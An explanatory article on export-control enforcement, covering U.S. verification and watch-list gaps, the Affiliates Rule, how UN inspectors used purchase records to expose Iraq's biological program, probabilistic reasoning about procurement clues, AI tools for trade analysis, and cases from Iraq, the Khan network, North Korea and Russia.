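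The number of visits is small. According to GAO, the bureau carried out 1,509 checks of both kinds in 2023 and processed 37,943 license applications. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 642 post-shipment verifications for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years, or roughly one for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total covers all exports, including goods such as T-shirts that don't need inspection.

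More worryingly, the audit found that 99 of those 642 cases were still open in the case system, and in 23 of them nobody had made the visit. Managers learned this only from the auditors, because the system can't send reminders and somebody has to look up each case by hand. According to the earlier of the two audits, the bureau has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

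### Watch lists

A visit or an investigation can help with later applications only if somebody records the result where the next reviewer will see it. In the United States, the bureau compares the parties to each application with an internal watch list. Officials examine an application more closely if there is a match, but they don't automatically refuse it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that one such list, with about 50,000 names, lacked 147 parties that belonged on it by the bureau's own reasoning, including five that the bureau itself had barred from exporting. Nobody had defined who should be on the list, and at least two names were missing because each member of staff thought someone else had added them. The screening software also read only certain boxes on the application form, and the box where applicants were told to list extra parties was not one of them. Over eight years,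 at least 1,187 applications named parties that the software never checked. The Commerce Department disputed the report's findings, although officials had confirmed that the 147 names were missing and said they knew about the software fault.

The 2026 audits didn't repeat these tests, so they don't show whether the bureau has fixed the old faults. They found that bad results still often failed to reach the list. After the 94 unverified checks relating to Russia and Belarus, specialists added the parties promptly in only 26 cases and never added them in 15. One addition took 706 days. In another case, a company hadn't answered a visit request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The visiting officer recommended putting it on a public list of buyers that the government can't verify, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

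Reviewing officials also don't always see relevant information that the government already has. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review American applications alongside Commerce, much as the British ministries do. GAO found in 2025 that Commerce keeps its reports on how risky particular foreign parties are on a classified site, separate from the system the departments use for reviews. Few Defense and Energy officials have access, and the Energy Department doesn't always know that a report exists. Some officials have recommended refusing an application just to start the formal dispute procedure, in which everyone receives the full information.

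### Who is the end user?

Both the watch list and the second test of fit depend on officials knowing who the buyer is. A company can change its name or set up a subsidiary far more easily than it can change what it does, so some red flags concern a new customer's links to companies under restrictions. One applies when the customer shares senior managers with such a company, and another when it orders an item that the supplier had designed for one.

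The main American list of restricted buyers is the Entity List, which the government created in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and now uses much more widely. Until 2025, a restriction on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless the government had listed them separately. A listed company could therefore create a new firm and buy through it until officials noticed. The government kept publishing rules to add such firms, but listed companies could create more.

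In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to solve this with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which it calls the Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. In the bureau's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Their shares add up to 50 percent, so the restrictions cover C, and the stricter of the two owners' license requirements applies. If C owns half of Company D, the restrictions also cover D.

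The rule covers D even though A and B together hold only 25 percent of it when the shares along the chain are multiplied. A company in which A directly holds 49 percent is not automatically covered, although that stake is far larger. In such cases, a large minority holding or an overlapping board is a red flag that obliges the exporter to investigate further. Any fixed threshold will produce some anomalies like this, because officials care whether the goods will reach the listed company, and ownership is only a rough guide to that.

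The larger change for exporters was that they would have a duty to determine who owned their customers. Previously they could compare a customer's name with a published list, but under the new rule the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't establish how much would have to resolve the question, get a license or find an exception. Exporters could be liable even for an honest mistake. The bureau acknowledged that accurate ownership data are hard to obtain in some countries. It expected the Entity List changes to bring only about 170 more license applications a year. That figure leaves out sales that exporters would abandon because they couldn't trace the owners.

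The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China. For now, a legally distinct subsidiary again counts as a separate end user unless the government lists it by name, even if a listed company owns all of it.

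## How can many ordinary purchases reveal a weapons program?

Officials can also link companies by what they buy, regardless of who owns the companies. Suppose one company orders a tank, another orders a pump and a third orders valves that fit both. Each order looks ordinary, but together they may mean that a single customer is buying equipment for a plant through all three companies.

Procurement pattern analysis means inferring a program's purpose from many purchases taken together. An analyst collects the records, works out which purchases served the same end user, and compares the whole set with what that user's declared work needs and with what a weapons program would need. The most suspicious purchases are far too large or of the wrong kind for the declared work but would suit a weapons program well.

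Iraq is the best-documented example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the country until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, did so in 2002 and 2003. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) describes how the inspectors used purchase records.

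### Collecting the records and linking them

A single purchase leaves records in many places. The buyer writes a specification and invites offers, the supplier signs a contract, a bank issues a letter of credit to guarantee payment, an insurer covers the cargo, and shippers and customs officers fill out their own forms. The records held abroad remain even if the buyer destroys its own copies. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programs. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions. Only some of the suppliers knew what the goods were for.

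At first, the inspectors relied mainly on the governments of supplier countries for information. Some were unwilling to reveal how much help Iraq had received from their countries, and they released their most sensitive information only once the inspectors had shown they could keep it confidential. The inspectors also approached suppliers directly, and other governments told them about Iraqi contacts with middlemen. Inside Iraq they read serial numbers and shipping labels, searched ministries and companies, examined bank accounts, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers.

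Iraq's own declarations were surprisingly useful. Iraqi officials knew the inspectors had information from some suppliers, but not how much, so they often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

The inspectors next had to link each purchase to its real user. Iraq had bought goods for its weapons programs through organizations that also did civilian work. The state oil refining organization handled contracts for the chemical program, and some laboratory equipment for the biological program came through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health. The buyer's name alone would have suggested a refinery or a hospital. The crates often carried a code for the end user, though, and the codes on bank accounts, contracts and letters of credit identified the organization whose budget had paid. To make good use of the bank records, the inspectors already had to know how Iraq organized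 and financed its programs.

Vague records made this harder. In 1994 Iraq gave UNSCOM a handwritten list of letters of credit that supposedly covered every import for the chemical weapons program. UNSCOM considered this a major breakthrough, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. But some entries described the goods too generally to identify them, and supplier governments provided little information to check them against. Iraq also falsely claimed to have declared everything. Documents the inspectors obtained in August 1995 showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for the main chemical weapons establishment, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

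### The growth media

Growth media are the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons program needs large amounts to produce bacteria in bulk. Until mid-1995 Iraq said that it had never had a biological weapons program, only a military research project with ten staff.

In 1988 an Iraqi state importing agency, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media. Iraq said the media were for hospital laboratories, but the United Nations (1995) reported that, by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, so the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms before the guarantee ran out.

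The media had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospital laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because media spoil quickly once opened. The agency had bought only a few types, and not the ones hospitals use most. The purchase therefore fit the declared use poorly, but the drums suited large-scale production, and the types suited bacteria that Iraq's military had admitted studying.

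When the inspectors tried to account for all of the media, they found about 22 tons in storage and 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, Iraq had sent none to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although it had plenty left. Iraq had earlier produced documents to show that the hospitals' media had been distributed, but it later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

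Iraq explained the excess and the packaging as a one-time mistake. This defense had some merit, because a single badly written order could account for the wrong quantity, packaging and types. The inspectors answered it with evidence from other purchases. Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and the inspectors had found additional supplies in large packages. The health ministry had also kept buying small quantities through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the other agency had bought 2¼ tons of the same ones.

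Iraq said that Al Hakam, a plant southwest of Baghdad, made animal feed, but its design included costly safety features that a feed plant doesn't need. Iraq had also bought a fermenter for the plant using an end-user certificate that falsely named another site and organization.

### From purchase records to an admission

UNSCOM's inspectors learned more about Al Hakam's purpose from foreign sales records than from visiting the plant. They had inspected it and other sites several years earlier, in 1991 and 1992, and seen equipment that could serve civilian or weapons work, but they found no conclusive evidence of a weapons program, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). Iraq had cleaned the sites before the first biological team arrived.

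In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to account for the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam. That December UNSCOM asked several governments about biological sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA reported that Israel provided documents on a British company's sale of ten tons of growth media. UNMOVIC instead credits the information to a former supplier, which the inspectors had identified from the original packaging of materials in Iraq. Both accounts could be true, since the inspectors were using several sources.

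UNSCOM used the supplier's data to press Iraq for an explanation. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted running an offensive program and producing biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. On August 7, General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run Iraq's weapons programs for long periods, fled the country. Ten days later, Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

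The purchase records were therefore only part of what exposed the program. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, and it had offered to address the biological question if that looked likely. The records were also much better evidence of production than of weapons. Iraq had put biological agents in munitions that it had previously declared as chemical weapons, so the inspectors had no unexplained munitions to ask about.

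Iraq also adapted its story to the evidence. The account it drafted in July included new figures for how much agent it had produced and how much media this had used. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had chosen the figures to explain the missing 17 tons. Revealing a discrepancy lets an honest buyer explain it, but also shows a dishonest buyer which numbers to change.

### The limits of the Iraqi case

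Iraq imported the growth media in 1988, but UNSCOM worked out their significance only in 1994 and 1995, after a war and several years of inspections. UNSCOM also had the authority to go anywhere in the country at any time, with the Security Council's support. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes these powers as unlikely to serve as a blueprint for future inspections. A licensing official in 1988 would have had neither the hospitals' consumption figures nor the right to inspect the warehouse.

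The UN later tried to analyze Iraq's purchases closer to real time. From 1996, both Iraq and its suppliers' governments had to notify the UN before certain dual-use items were shipped to Iraq. Inspectors could compare the two sets of notifications with Iraq's twice-yearly declarations and then check the goods on arrival. The system became less effective after the inspectors left in December 1998, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*. Suppliers' governments continued to send notifications, but Iraq stopped. Growth media didn't require notification, according to the United Nations (2005), even though they had done much to expose the biological program.

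Analysts can't find a weapons program through its purchases if it gets its equipment another way. Iraq took most of its equipment for producing biological agents from facilities that had acquired it earlier for legitimate purposes, so the sales would not have looked suspicious at the time. It also built Al Hakam without foreign contractors. According to the United Nations (2005), it did so because the presence of foreign companies at its main chemical weapons site had exposed that site's purpose. Export licensing slowed Iraq's purchases, but Iraq also changed how it bought equipment in response.

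Purchases can also suggest a weapons program that doesn't exist. Between 1999 and 2002 Iraq bought chemical processing equipment and DNA sequencers without the UN authorization it needed. The purchases looked like those of a weapons program, but UNMOVIC found that Iraq had used the goods for permitted purposes. American intelligence agencies made a far more serious mistake over the aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy before the 2003 war.

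### How much several clues prove

The value of a clue depends on how much more common it is among weapons buyers than among honest ones. Suppose 1 buyer in 10,000 works for a weapons program, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that oddly large orders are three times as common among weapons buyers as among honest ones. If a buyer places such an order, the odds become 3 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.03 percent.

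Each further clue of the same strength multiplies the odds by three again, provided that it is independent of the others. With n independent clues, the probability is

3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 9,999)

| Independent clues | The odds are multiplied by | Probability of a weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27% |
| 6 | 729 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 66% |

Six independent clues raise the probability of a weapons program to about 6.8 percent. That would justify some hard questions and perhaps a visit, but almost fourteen honest buyers would still show the same clues for every weapons buyer who did. It takes nine clues this weak to make a weapons program more likely than not.

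Clues are independent here if, once we know which kind of buyer we are dealing with, seeing one doesn't make the others more likely. Iraq's explanation for the growth media shows how clues can fail to be independent. If an honest clerk orders a hundred times too much of something, the supplier will probably send it in industrial drums, and the buyer will have to find an unusual place to store it. An analyst who counts the quantity, the drums and the warehouse as three clues has counted the clerk's mistake three times. If six clues overlap so much that only three are really independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27 instead of 729. The probability is then about 0.27 percent, or one twenty-fifth of what the analyst thought.

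Most real clues overlap only partly. For each new clue, the analyst should ask how much more common it is among weapons buyers than honest buyers when both already show the earlier clues. Drums add almost nothing once we know the order was enormous. The later purchases of growth media added a lot, because a clerk who makes one mistake is not especially likely to repeat it in each of the next two years.

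By the same arithmetic, linking records matters a great deal. If six companies each make one of the six purchases and nobody knows that they all buy for the same customer, the probability for each company stays at 0.03 percent. Linking them raises it more than 200-fold, to 6.8 percent, without any new information about a single purchase. Finding a better clue helps much less. A clue six times as common among weapons buyers as among other buyers would raise the probability only to 0.06 percent. To reach 6.8 percent alone, it would have to be 729 times as common, which is hardly plausible for a purchase that factories and hospitals also make.

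Mistaken links can do just as much harm. An analyst who confuses two companies with similar names can combine their innocent purchases into a suspicious pattern. Large organizations such as ministries and universities are a particular problem because they make thousands of purchases, and anyone who searches those purchases for the parts of a weapons program will probably find a few.

The analyst also has to account for missing clues. Suppose that 30 percent of weapons buyers and 10 percent of honest buyers show each clue. Each missing clue multiplies the odds that a buyer is seeking weapons by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A buyer who shows four of the six clues has about a 0.5 percent probability of being a weapons buyer, whereas counting only those four would give 0.8 percent. Waiting for all six clues would be a poor policy because only about 7 in 10,000 weapons buyers would show them all.

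All these figures depend on the starting odds. Iraq was not an average buyer in 1995, since it had used chemical weapons and admitted to military research on biological agents. For a country with a 1 in 10 chance of hiding a program, three independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability to 75 percent. Officials can therefore reasonably react differently to the same purchases by two buyers, but if they overestimate the starting odds, ordinary purchases will seem to confirm their suspicions.

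### Who does this work now

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, set up a unit of analysts who specialize in trade in November 2004, after the discovery of covert networks supplying nuclear programs in several countries. Until then it had no specific tools for dealing with such networks.

IAEA analysts use a method similar to the one used in Iraq. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how they collect a country's declarations, trade statistics, company websites and records of the IAEA's own technical assistance. They check whether the quantities, dates, places, names and descriptions agree, and look for transactions that don't fit. The IAEA can then ask the country for an explanation or, where its agreement with the country allows, send inspectors. Marinova (2014) writes in *Analysis of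 Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* that trade information is valuable partly because it doesn't come from the country's declarations. Analysts also use it to estimate what a country could make for itself, which helps when a program buys little abroad.

But Stewart points out in *'Catch-All' and End Use Controls* that the IAEA doesn't see illicit trade itself. He argues that those in a position to know about suspicious purchases often can't act on them, so governments have to share intelligence and information about refusals and attempted purchases.

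Banks see the same trade through the payments and letters of credit they handle. Their documents often describe goods only in general terms, but controls can depend on the exact model, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Trade finance's new front line*. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with Iraq's handwritten list.

Licensing agencies have not always had good tools for linking records. In 2022, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* found that analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and that their main databases crashed routinely. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, Congress has since increased the bureau's 2026 budget by 23 percent, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. In September 2025, a Lawfare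 article criticized American enforcement of AI hardware controls for punishing violations after the fact instead of looking for smuggling routes in advance.

Analysts also need time. At UNSCOM the same small staff planned the inspections and assessed the results, so they had little time to study the large amount of information arriving from outside. UNMOVIC divided the work between two departments and planned to rotate people between them, so that the analysts would know how the inspectors had gathered the data. UNMOVIC admits that this arrangement had major shortcomings in practice.

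### What AI can add

AI may be most useful for linking records, which takes people a long time and contributes a lot to the result. One method is to build a knowledge graph, a database of companies, people, addresses and shipments and the connections between them. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), based on a January 2025 expert workshop, recommends exploring such graphs, partly because they can reduce language models' factual errors. It reports that AI was already helping analysts decide which public information to read first, but concludes that AI could not replace them or recommend findings about a country. AI models have improved greatly since the workshop, but even a much better model can't link a purchase that nobody has recorded, and a false certificate can mislead it unless it has other information to check the certificate against.

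According to SIPRI (2025), some governments are considering using distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single party can alter unnoticed, to verify trade and the authenticity of trade documents. This would make it harder to change a certificate after it was recorded, but the ledger would also preserve any false statements the certificate already contained.

AI can also search for unusual shipments even when no one has specified in advance what a suspicious one looks like. Bin Ramli (2025) tried this in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, using 100,000 trade records for a different treaty, which protects the ozone layer. The system grouped shipments by value and weight, picked out those with unusual prices per kilogram, flagged vague descriptions, and combined the results into a score. It marked 1,288 shipments as high priority for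 customs officers to review.

These are leads, and an odd price may just be a typing error. Even a rate of 1.3 percent, applied to five years of American exports to China and Hong Kong, would give about 120,000 shipments to review, compared with the 642 visits that the Bureau of Industry and Security made there. The system also scores each shipment individually, so it doesn't detect when six ordinary orders for one customer are suspicious together.

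An earlier pilot project came closer to that problem. *Signals in the Noise*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, both American nonprofits, used machine learning to search more than four million public records for illicit nuclear trade. They obtained 50 new leads, and the US government later put at least ten of the entities they identified on a control list. The listings are encouraging because officials came to suspect the same entities, but they don't establish that the other leads were wrong or show how many illicit buyers the method missed.

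No one has a good estimate of how often such systems would detect a real weapons program. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulate a race between technologies for hiding nuclear programs and technologies for finding them. Over ten years, the probability of an undetected program is 16 percent if AI progress is limited, and 30 percent if AI helps proliferators more and countries take advantage of weak detection. These results depend on starting scores and growth rates that the researchers chose, and the paper presents the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. Measuring the real detection rate would require testing the systems on many confirmed weapons programs, and there have been few.

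## Did the controls stop or slow weapons programs?

The shortage of confirmed weapons programs also makes export controls hard to test. No one can observe how much further Iraq's programs would have got in the 1980s without export licensing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it was probably impossible to quantify the cost and delay that controls impose on a weapons program. Nearly all the evidence on whether controls worked depends on an argument about what would have happened without them.

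### What would count as evidence

Most signs that controls are working can also have other causes. If controls work, weapons programs should run short of materials, fall behind schedule, pay more than other buyers and abandon some of their plans, and governments should intercept some shipments. But a program may lack a chemical because its managers forgot to order it, or abandon a plan because it was a bad one, and complicated weapons are often late even when their builders can buy whatever they like. Interceptions are particularly hard to interpret, because a rise from five a year to ten could mean that customs officers have improved or that smuggling has doubled.

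High prices are somewhat better evidence, since a buyer who could get the goods openly wouldn't pay a smuggler's markup. They show that the controls made the goods more expensive, but not that the controls stopped the buyer from getting them.

GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) estimates how Russia's economy would have grown without the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. The auditors combined six other countries, including Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, into a weighted average whose growth had closely tracked Russia's before 2022. Russia's growth was about 6 percentage points below this average in 2022, but the auditors found no statistically significant difference in 2023 and 2024. The estimate can't separate the effect of export controls from that of other sanctions or the war itself. Even a combined estimate like this isn't possible for nuclear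 programs, because there are too few of them to average.

GAO found that the U.S. agencies responsible for the Russia measures couldn't fully assess their progress because they had not set targets linked to measurable outcomes. The Commerce and Treasury departments agreed with GAO's recommendations, and the State Department agreed in part.

### Why failures are better known than successes

Refused sales rarely make the news. Exporters don't want to advertise that they nearly supplied a missile factory, and governments don't want buyers to learn how officials found out. Many other sales never reach a licensing office because companies expect a refusal and don't bid. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions these abandoned sales as a cost to business, but some of them must also have kept goods out of weapons programs.

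Control failures become public through wars, inspections, trials and leaks. The Commerce Department released its list of export licenses for Iraq in March 1991, after American aircraft had bombed some of the licensed equipment. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis of that list by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, criticizes the department for normally refusing even to confirm that an application existed.

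Even a success that later becomes famous can stay secret for a while. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed nuclear equipment from a ship bound for Libya. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defense institute RUSI, they kept the seizure quiet at first, although American and British officials used it in private negotiations with the Libyan government.

This difference in publicity can badly distort the record. Suppose governments stop 80 of 100 attempts to buy weapons equipment, and that 4 of those successes and 10 of the 20 failures become public. Outsiders might conclude that the controls work 29 percent of the time, when the real figure is 80 percent. The record can also make controls look more effective than they are, because it omits purchases that no one has discovered. Officials who say they have many successes they can't discuss may be right,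 but outsiders can't check.

### Iraq before the Gulf War

Iraq relied heavily on more than 200 foreign suppliers, so the suppliers' governments had much they could withhold. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq imported about 95 percent of the precursors for its chemical weapons, the chemicals from which it made the agents. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as weapons plants.

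Until the mid-1980s those governments withheld very little. No international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological items or missile technology, so Iraq could deal directly with suppliers, who normally arranged the shipping.

The controls that followed had a noticeable effect on Iraq's weapons programs. Licensing of precursor chemicals began in 1984, and in 1987 seven countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of longer-range missiles and the technology to make them. By the late 1980s Iraq's chemical program was short of precursors and equipment. Iraq also tried and failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant. The missile restrictions held back a two-stage missile that Iraq was developing with another country.

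Iraq acknowledged these effects. Its acknowledgment is more persuasive than the same statement from an agency defending its budget, although Iraq was trying to get sanctions lifted and so also had reason to make its weapons programs sound weak.

Iraq responded by moving much of its buying to countries that had no controls or hadn't fully applied them. It placed orders through civilian bodies, used intermediaries and false statements about the end user, and bought more than it needed in case supplies became harder to get. These methods significantly raised the cost, but Iraq used them to obtain more than 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals.

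The refusal to sell fermentation equipment did not keep Iraq from producing biological agents either. Iraq took over civilian equipment and also produced some agent in a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. Iraq presumably produced less than it could have with a properly equipped weapons plant, but no one knows how much less.

UNMOVIC concluded that licensing "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's purchases before 1991 but didn't stop them. It partly blamed licensing systems that relied on end-user certificates without site visits. Timing probably mattered too, because Iraq had been buying freely since the 1970s and was already using chemical weapons when the first controls appeared. Its case therefore doesn't show how the same controls would have affected a program that was just starting.

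### Lists, judgment and information

The failures over Iraq had different causes, and a catch-all clause would have dealt with only some of them.

The control lists had gaps. In 1981 Iraq decided to enrich uranium with electromagnets, an old method that other countries had largely abandoned. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, from exportcontrols.info, reports that export controls were one factor in the choice, because Iraqi officials knew that the main equipment and software weren't on the suppliers' nuclear lists. Over the next decade Iraq bought machine tools, furnaces, electrical equipment and other goods for the program without its suppliers learning what they were for. Western intelligence agencies also missed the program, and its full extent became clear only after inspections began in 1991.

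A catch-all clause would have covered these purchases on paper, but apparently no exporter or official suspected enough to apply one.

American officials, by contrast, often had the information and mistakenly approved the sale anyway. Between 1985 and August 1990 the Commerce Department approved 771 licenses for Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion. In early 1988 it approved machine tools and lasers for an Iraqi company whose application gave the purpose as general military repair, including "rocketcases". The company was buying equipment for a project to extend the range of Iraq's Scud missiles. In November 1986 the Pentagon had warned Commerce in writing that a large Iraqi site was developing missiles. Commerce approved eight computer sales to the organization behind the site, seven of them after the warning.

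The Wisconsin Project was not neutral about these cases, since it used them to argue that Congress should take licensing away from the Commerce Department. The $1.5 billion figure is also higher than what Iraq received, because a license only permits shipment and exporters didn't have to report how much of it they had used. But the buyer named the rocket cases in its own application, and a catch-all clause can't prevent a sale that an official approves after reading that.

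Overworked reviewers can make the same mistakes as reviewers with bad judgment. In the 1980s German officials often accepted a buyer's declaration without checking it. According to a German lawyer cited by exportcontrols.info, about 85 people at the export office processed 100,000 applications in 1988, or nearly 1,200 each. After a series of scandals, the office had four times as many staff and 25,000 applications a year, or about 75 each.

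Agencies also kept information from one another, or declined to receive it. An interagency group was supposed to evaluate nuclear-related exports, but it saw only 24 of the 771 American cases. The Pentagon therefore had no say on the proliferation risk in about 97 percent of them. In 1987 the National Security Council decided to block the sale of a computer designed for wind-tunnel tests on missiles, then learned that it had shipped eight months earlier. When the CIA convened the export agencies in 1989 to warn them about Iraq, Commerce refused to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated".

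The sale of industrial furnaces to Iraq involved all these problems. In 1989 a New Jersey company told the Commerce Department that a furnace it wanted to sell to Iraq could help a nuclear program. Iraq said it needed the furnace to make artificial limbs for men wounded in the war with Iran. It was also buying three other furnaces from the same company and its Scottish subsidiary, and together the four far exceeded what artificial limbs required. Commerce replied that the furnace didn't need a license.

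The furnace seemed harmless partly because, as supplied, it wasn't suited to the most dangerous work. But in January 1990 the government licensed machinery that could have made it suitable. Nobody seems to have connected the two decisions until June 1990, when someone outside the government told the Pentagon about the furnace sale and the White House blocked it.

The United States already had a rule covering unlisted goods for nuclear use, which officials could use to stop the furnaces. To apply it, they needed to look at the four furnaces and the machinery together and compare them with the number of artificial limbs Iraq was likely to make.

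### The Khan network

By 2003 the United States, Britain and Germany all had laws covering unlisted goods. They faced a private network that could supply most of a nuclear program. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment, used that program's purchasing network to sell to other countries. He had supplied Iran and North Korea and agreed to sell Libya a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to RUSI, the plant needed about a million parts.

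A factory in Malaysia with about thirty permanent staff made some of the parts. The Malaysian Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that the staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The factory bought 300 tons of aluminum from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, and the order aroused no suspicion because the metal wasn't a controlled item. A consultant whom the network had placed in the factory took back the drawings when each part was finished, supposedly to protect trade secrets. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent four shipments to Dubai.

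On October 4, 2003, the ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where the authorities removed five containers holding thousands of the parts. The police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who said they could fit many industrial or household devices. The specialists couldn't say which one without seeing most of the assembly.

This opinion is plausible, although it was convenient for the factory, which belonged to a company controlled by the Malaysian prime minister's son, according to The Washington Times (2004). It suggests that even a well-trained inspector in Malaysia would have had trouble stopping the shipment by examining it. Malaysia was also not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group's guidelines didn't apply to its exports.

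The interception was possible because American and British agencies had informants inside the network and knew the ship was leaving the Persian Gulf with centrifuge parts for Libya. An American official quoted in DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to intercept such cargoes. No licensing official had refused a license. The seizure missed a container of parts for advanced centrifuges, which the ship carried on to Libya, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

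The consequences were still large. Libya renounced its nuclear program in December 2003. The investigation also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where authorities found a system for operating 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

David Albright, an American specialist on nuclear proliferation, called the affair "a major failure of export controls" in an article published by Zawya (2004). That seems right as far as licensing goes. The network had bought from suppliers in several countries for years, and the Malaysian police reported that some of these suppliers were believed to know what their products might be for.

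Controls may have made Khan's customers worse off, since buyers who could have gone to the original manufacturers would not have accepted his equipment or his prices. Much of what he sold was second-hand equipment from Pakistan, and some of it was so poor that he had to replace it. The CIA thought he had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans said $200 million.

Controls probably don't explain why Libya made so little progress, though. Much of its equipment barely left the packing crates, and some accounts blame a lack of people and institutions able to use it, a problem that cheaper and better centrifuges would not have solved.

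### Aluminum tubes for North Korea

A 2003 shipment to North Korea comes closer to a success for catch-all controls. That April, after German intelligence warned France, authorities found 214 aluminum tubes aboard a French freighter at an Egyptian port. The shipping documents named the Chinese aeronautics industry as the customer. According to DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003), German prosecutors said the tubes were for North Korea's nuclear weapons program, and the exporter went on trial that October. Prosecutors charged him with failing to obtain a license, as OODA Loop's *German trio face arms charges* also reports.

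Neither account names the legal clause, so this is probably a catch-all case. The defense complained that the German authorities had first approved the shipment and then objected. If the license requirement did depend on the tubes' real destination, it gave prosecutors a case they might not otherwise have had. But the tubes had already left Germany, and getting them back took an intelligence tip.

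The seizure probably caused some delay, but it didn't stop North Korea from enriching uranium. When an American nuclear scientist visited one of its plants in 2010, about 2,000 centrifuges appeared to be running.

### Russia since 2022

Russia already has nuclear weapons, and the controls on it since 2022 rely mainly on lists of goods, named companies and Russia as the destination, so they aren't a direct test of catch-all clauses. But they help show whether governments can keep ordinary electronics and machine parts from a determined country, and trade statistics make the results much easier to follow than in Iraq's case.

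The European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up a common list of 50 categories of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The list includes computer chips, bearings and machine tools. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 39 governments with substantially similar controls on Russia, a group that does not include China.

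Adjusted for inflation, world exports of the listed goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023, according to GAO. The Commerce Department estimated that in 2023 Russia got $5 billion less of these critical goods than it had probably tried to buy.

In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, which follows the trade through 2025 for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) also find that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to their pre-invasion level. Russia's expanding arms industry needed more of the goods during this time, so a simple comparison with 2021 probably understates the effect. But companies also left Russia to avoid the risk of sanctions or bad publicity, and not all of those departures can be attributed to export controls.

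Russia now gets at least three quarters of the listed goods from China, compared with 25–30 percent before the war. In 2025 it paid China about 300 percent more for them than China's other customers did. Its markup over the world market price, across all suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on choices such as how to treat extreme prices.

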